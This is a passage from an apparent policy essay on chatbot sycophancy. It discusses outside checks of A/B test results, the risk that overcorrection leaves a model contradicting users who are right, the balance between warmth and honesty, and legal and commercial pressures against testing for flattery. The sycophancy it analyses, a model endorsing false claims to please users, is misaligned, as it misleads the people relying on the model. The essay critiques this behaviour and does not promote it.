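Finally, outsiders could check the A/B results. The GPT-6 Astra system card has sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so OpenAI already lets outsiders examine its models for some problems. Checking for flattery would require data on users as well as the model, but totals for each version would often be enough, so the company often wouldn't need to hand over anyone's conversations.

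### Costs and objections

A developer that overcorrects for flattery could end up with a chatbot that contradicts users even when they are right. Suppose users are right about 80 of every 100 claims they make. A model that always agrees endorses 20 false claims. If it disagrees at random half the time, it endorses only 10 false claims, but also contradicts 40 true ones. Its sycophancy score has halved, but its total mistakes have risen from 20 to 50. A test that includes only false claims would show this as an improvement, so developers have to test true claims as well.

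A chatbot can also be right but unpleasant, as many users found GPT-5. Some people want comfort, and a company serves them poorly if it withholds comfort because an auditor might call it flattery. OpenAI warns in the revised Spec that a model risks being paternalistic if it privately decides what someone "really" wants.

Letting users choose the chatbot's tone answers part of this objection. OpenAI lets tone adapt to hints in the conversation, but users must ask explicitly if they want the model to be less truthful or objective. In principle, somebody could choose a warm chatbot and still get an honest opinion of their spa plan. But given what Ibrahim and colleagues found about warmth training, a developer would have to check that the warm setting doesn't also make the chatbot agree with users who haven't asked it to.

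Companies may also fear that the records would be used against them. A log showing that managers knew about the flattery would help a plaintiff, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to run the test. Voluntary record-keeping could therefore put the most careful companies at a disadvantage. A rule requiring every large developer to test would remove the benefit of not knowing.

Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in June 2026 that it persists. If flattery brings people back, a company that removes it could lose users to a competitor that doesn't. An independent reviewer inside the company would face the same pressure indirectly, since managers who dislike the reviewer's decisions can replace the reviewer or cut the budget. Outside access to the results would make this harder to hide, and companies would have less reason to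 resist giving that access if their competitors had to give it too.
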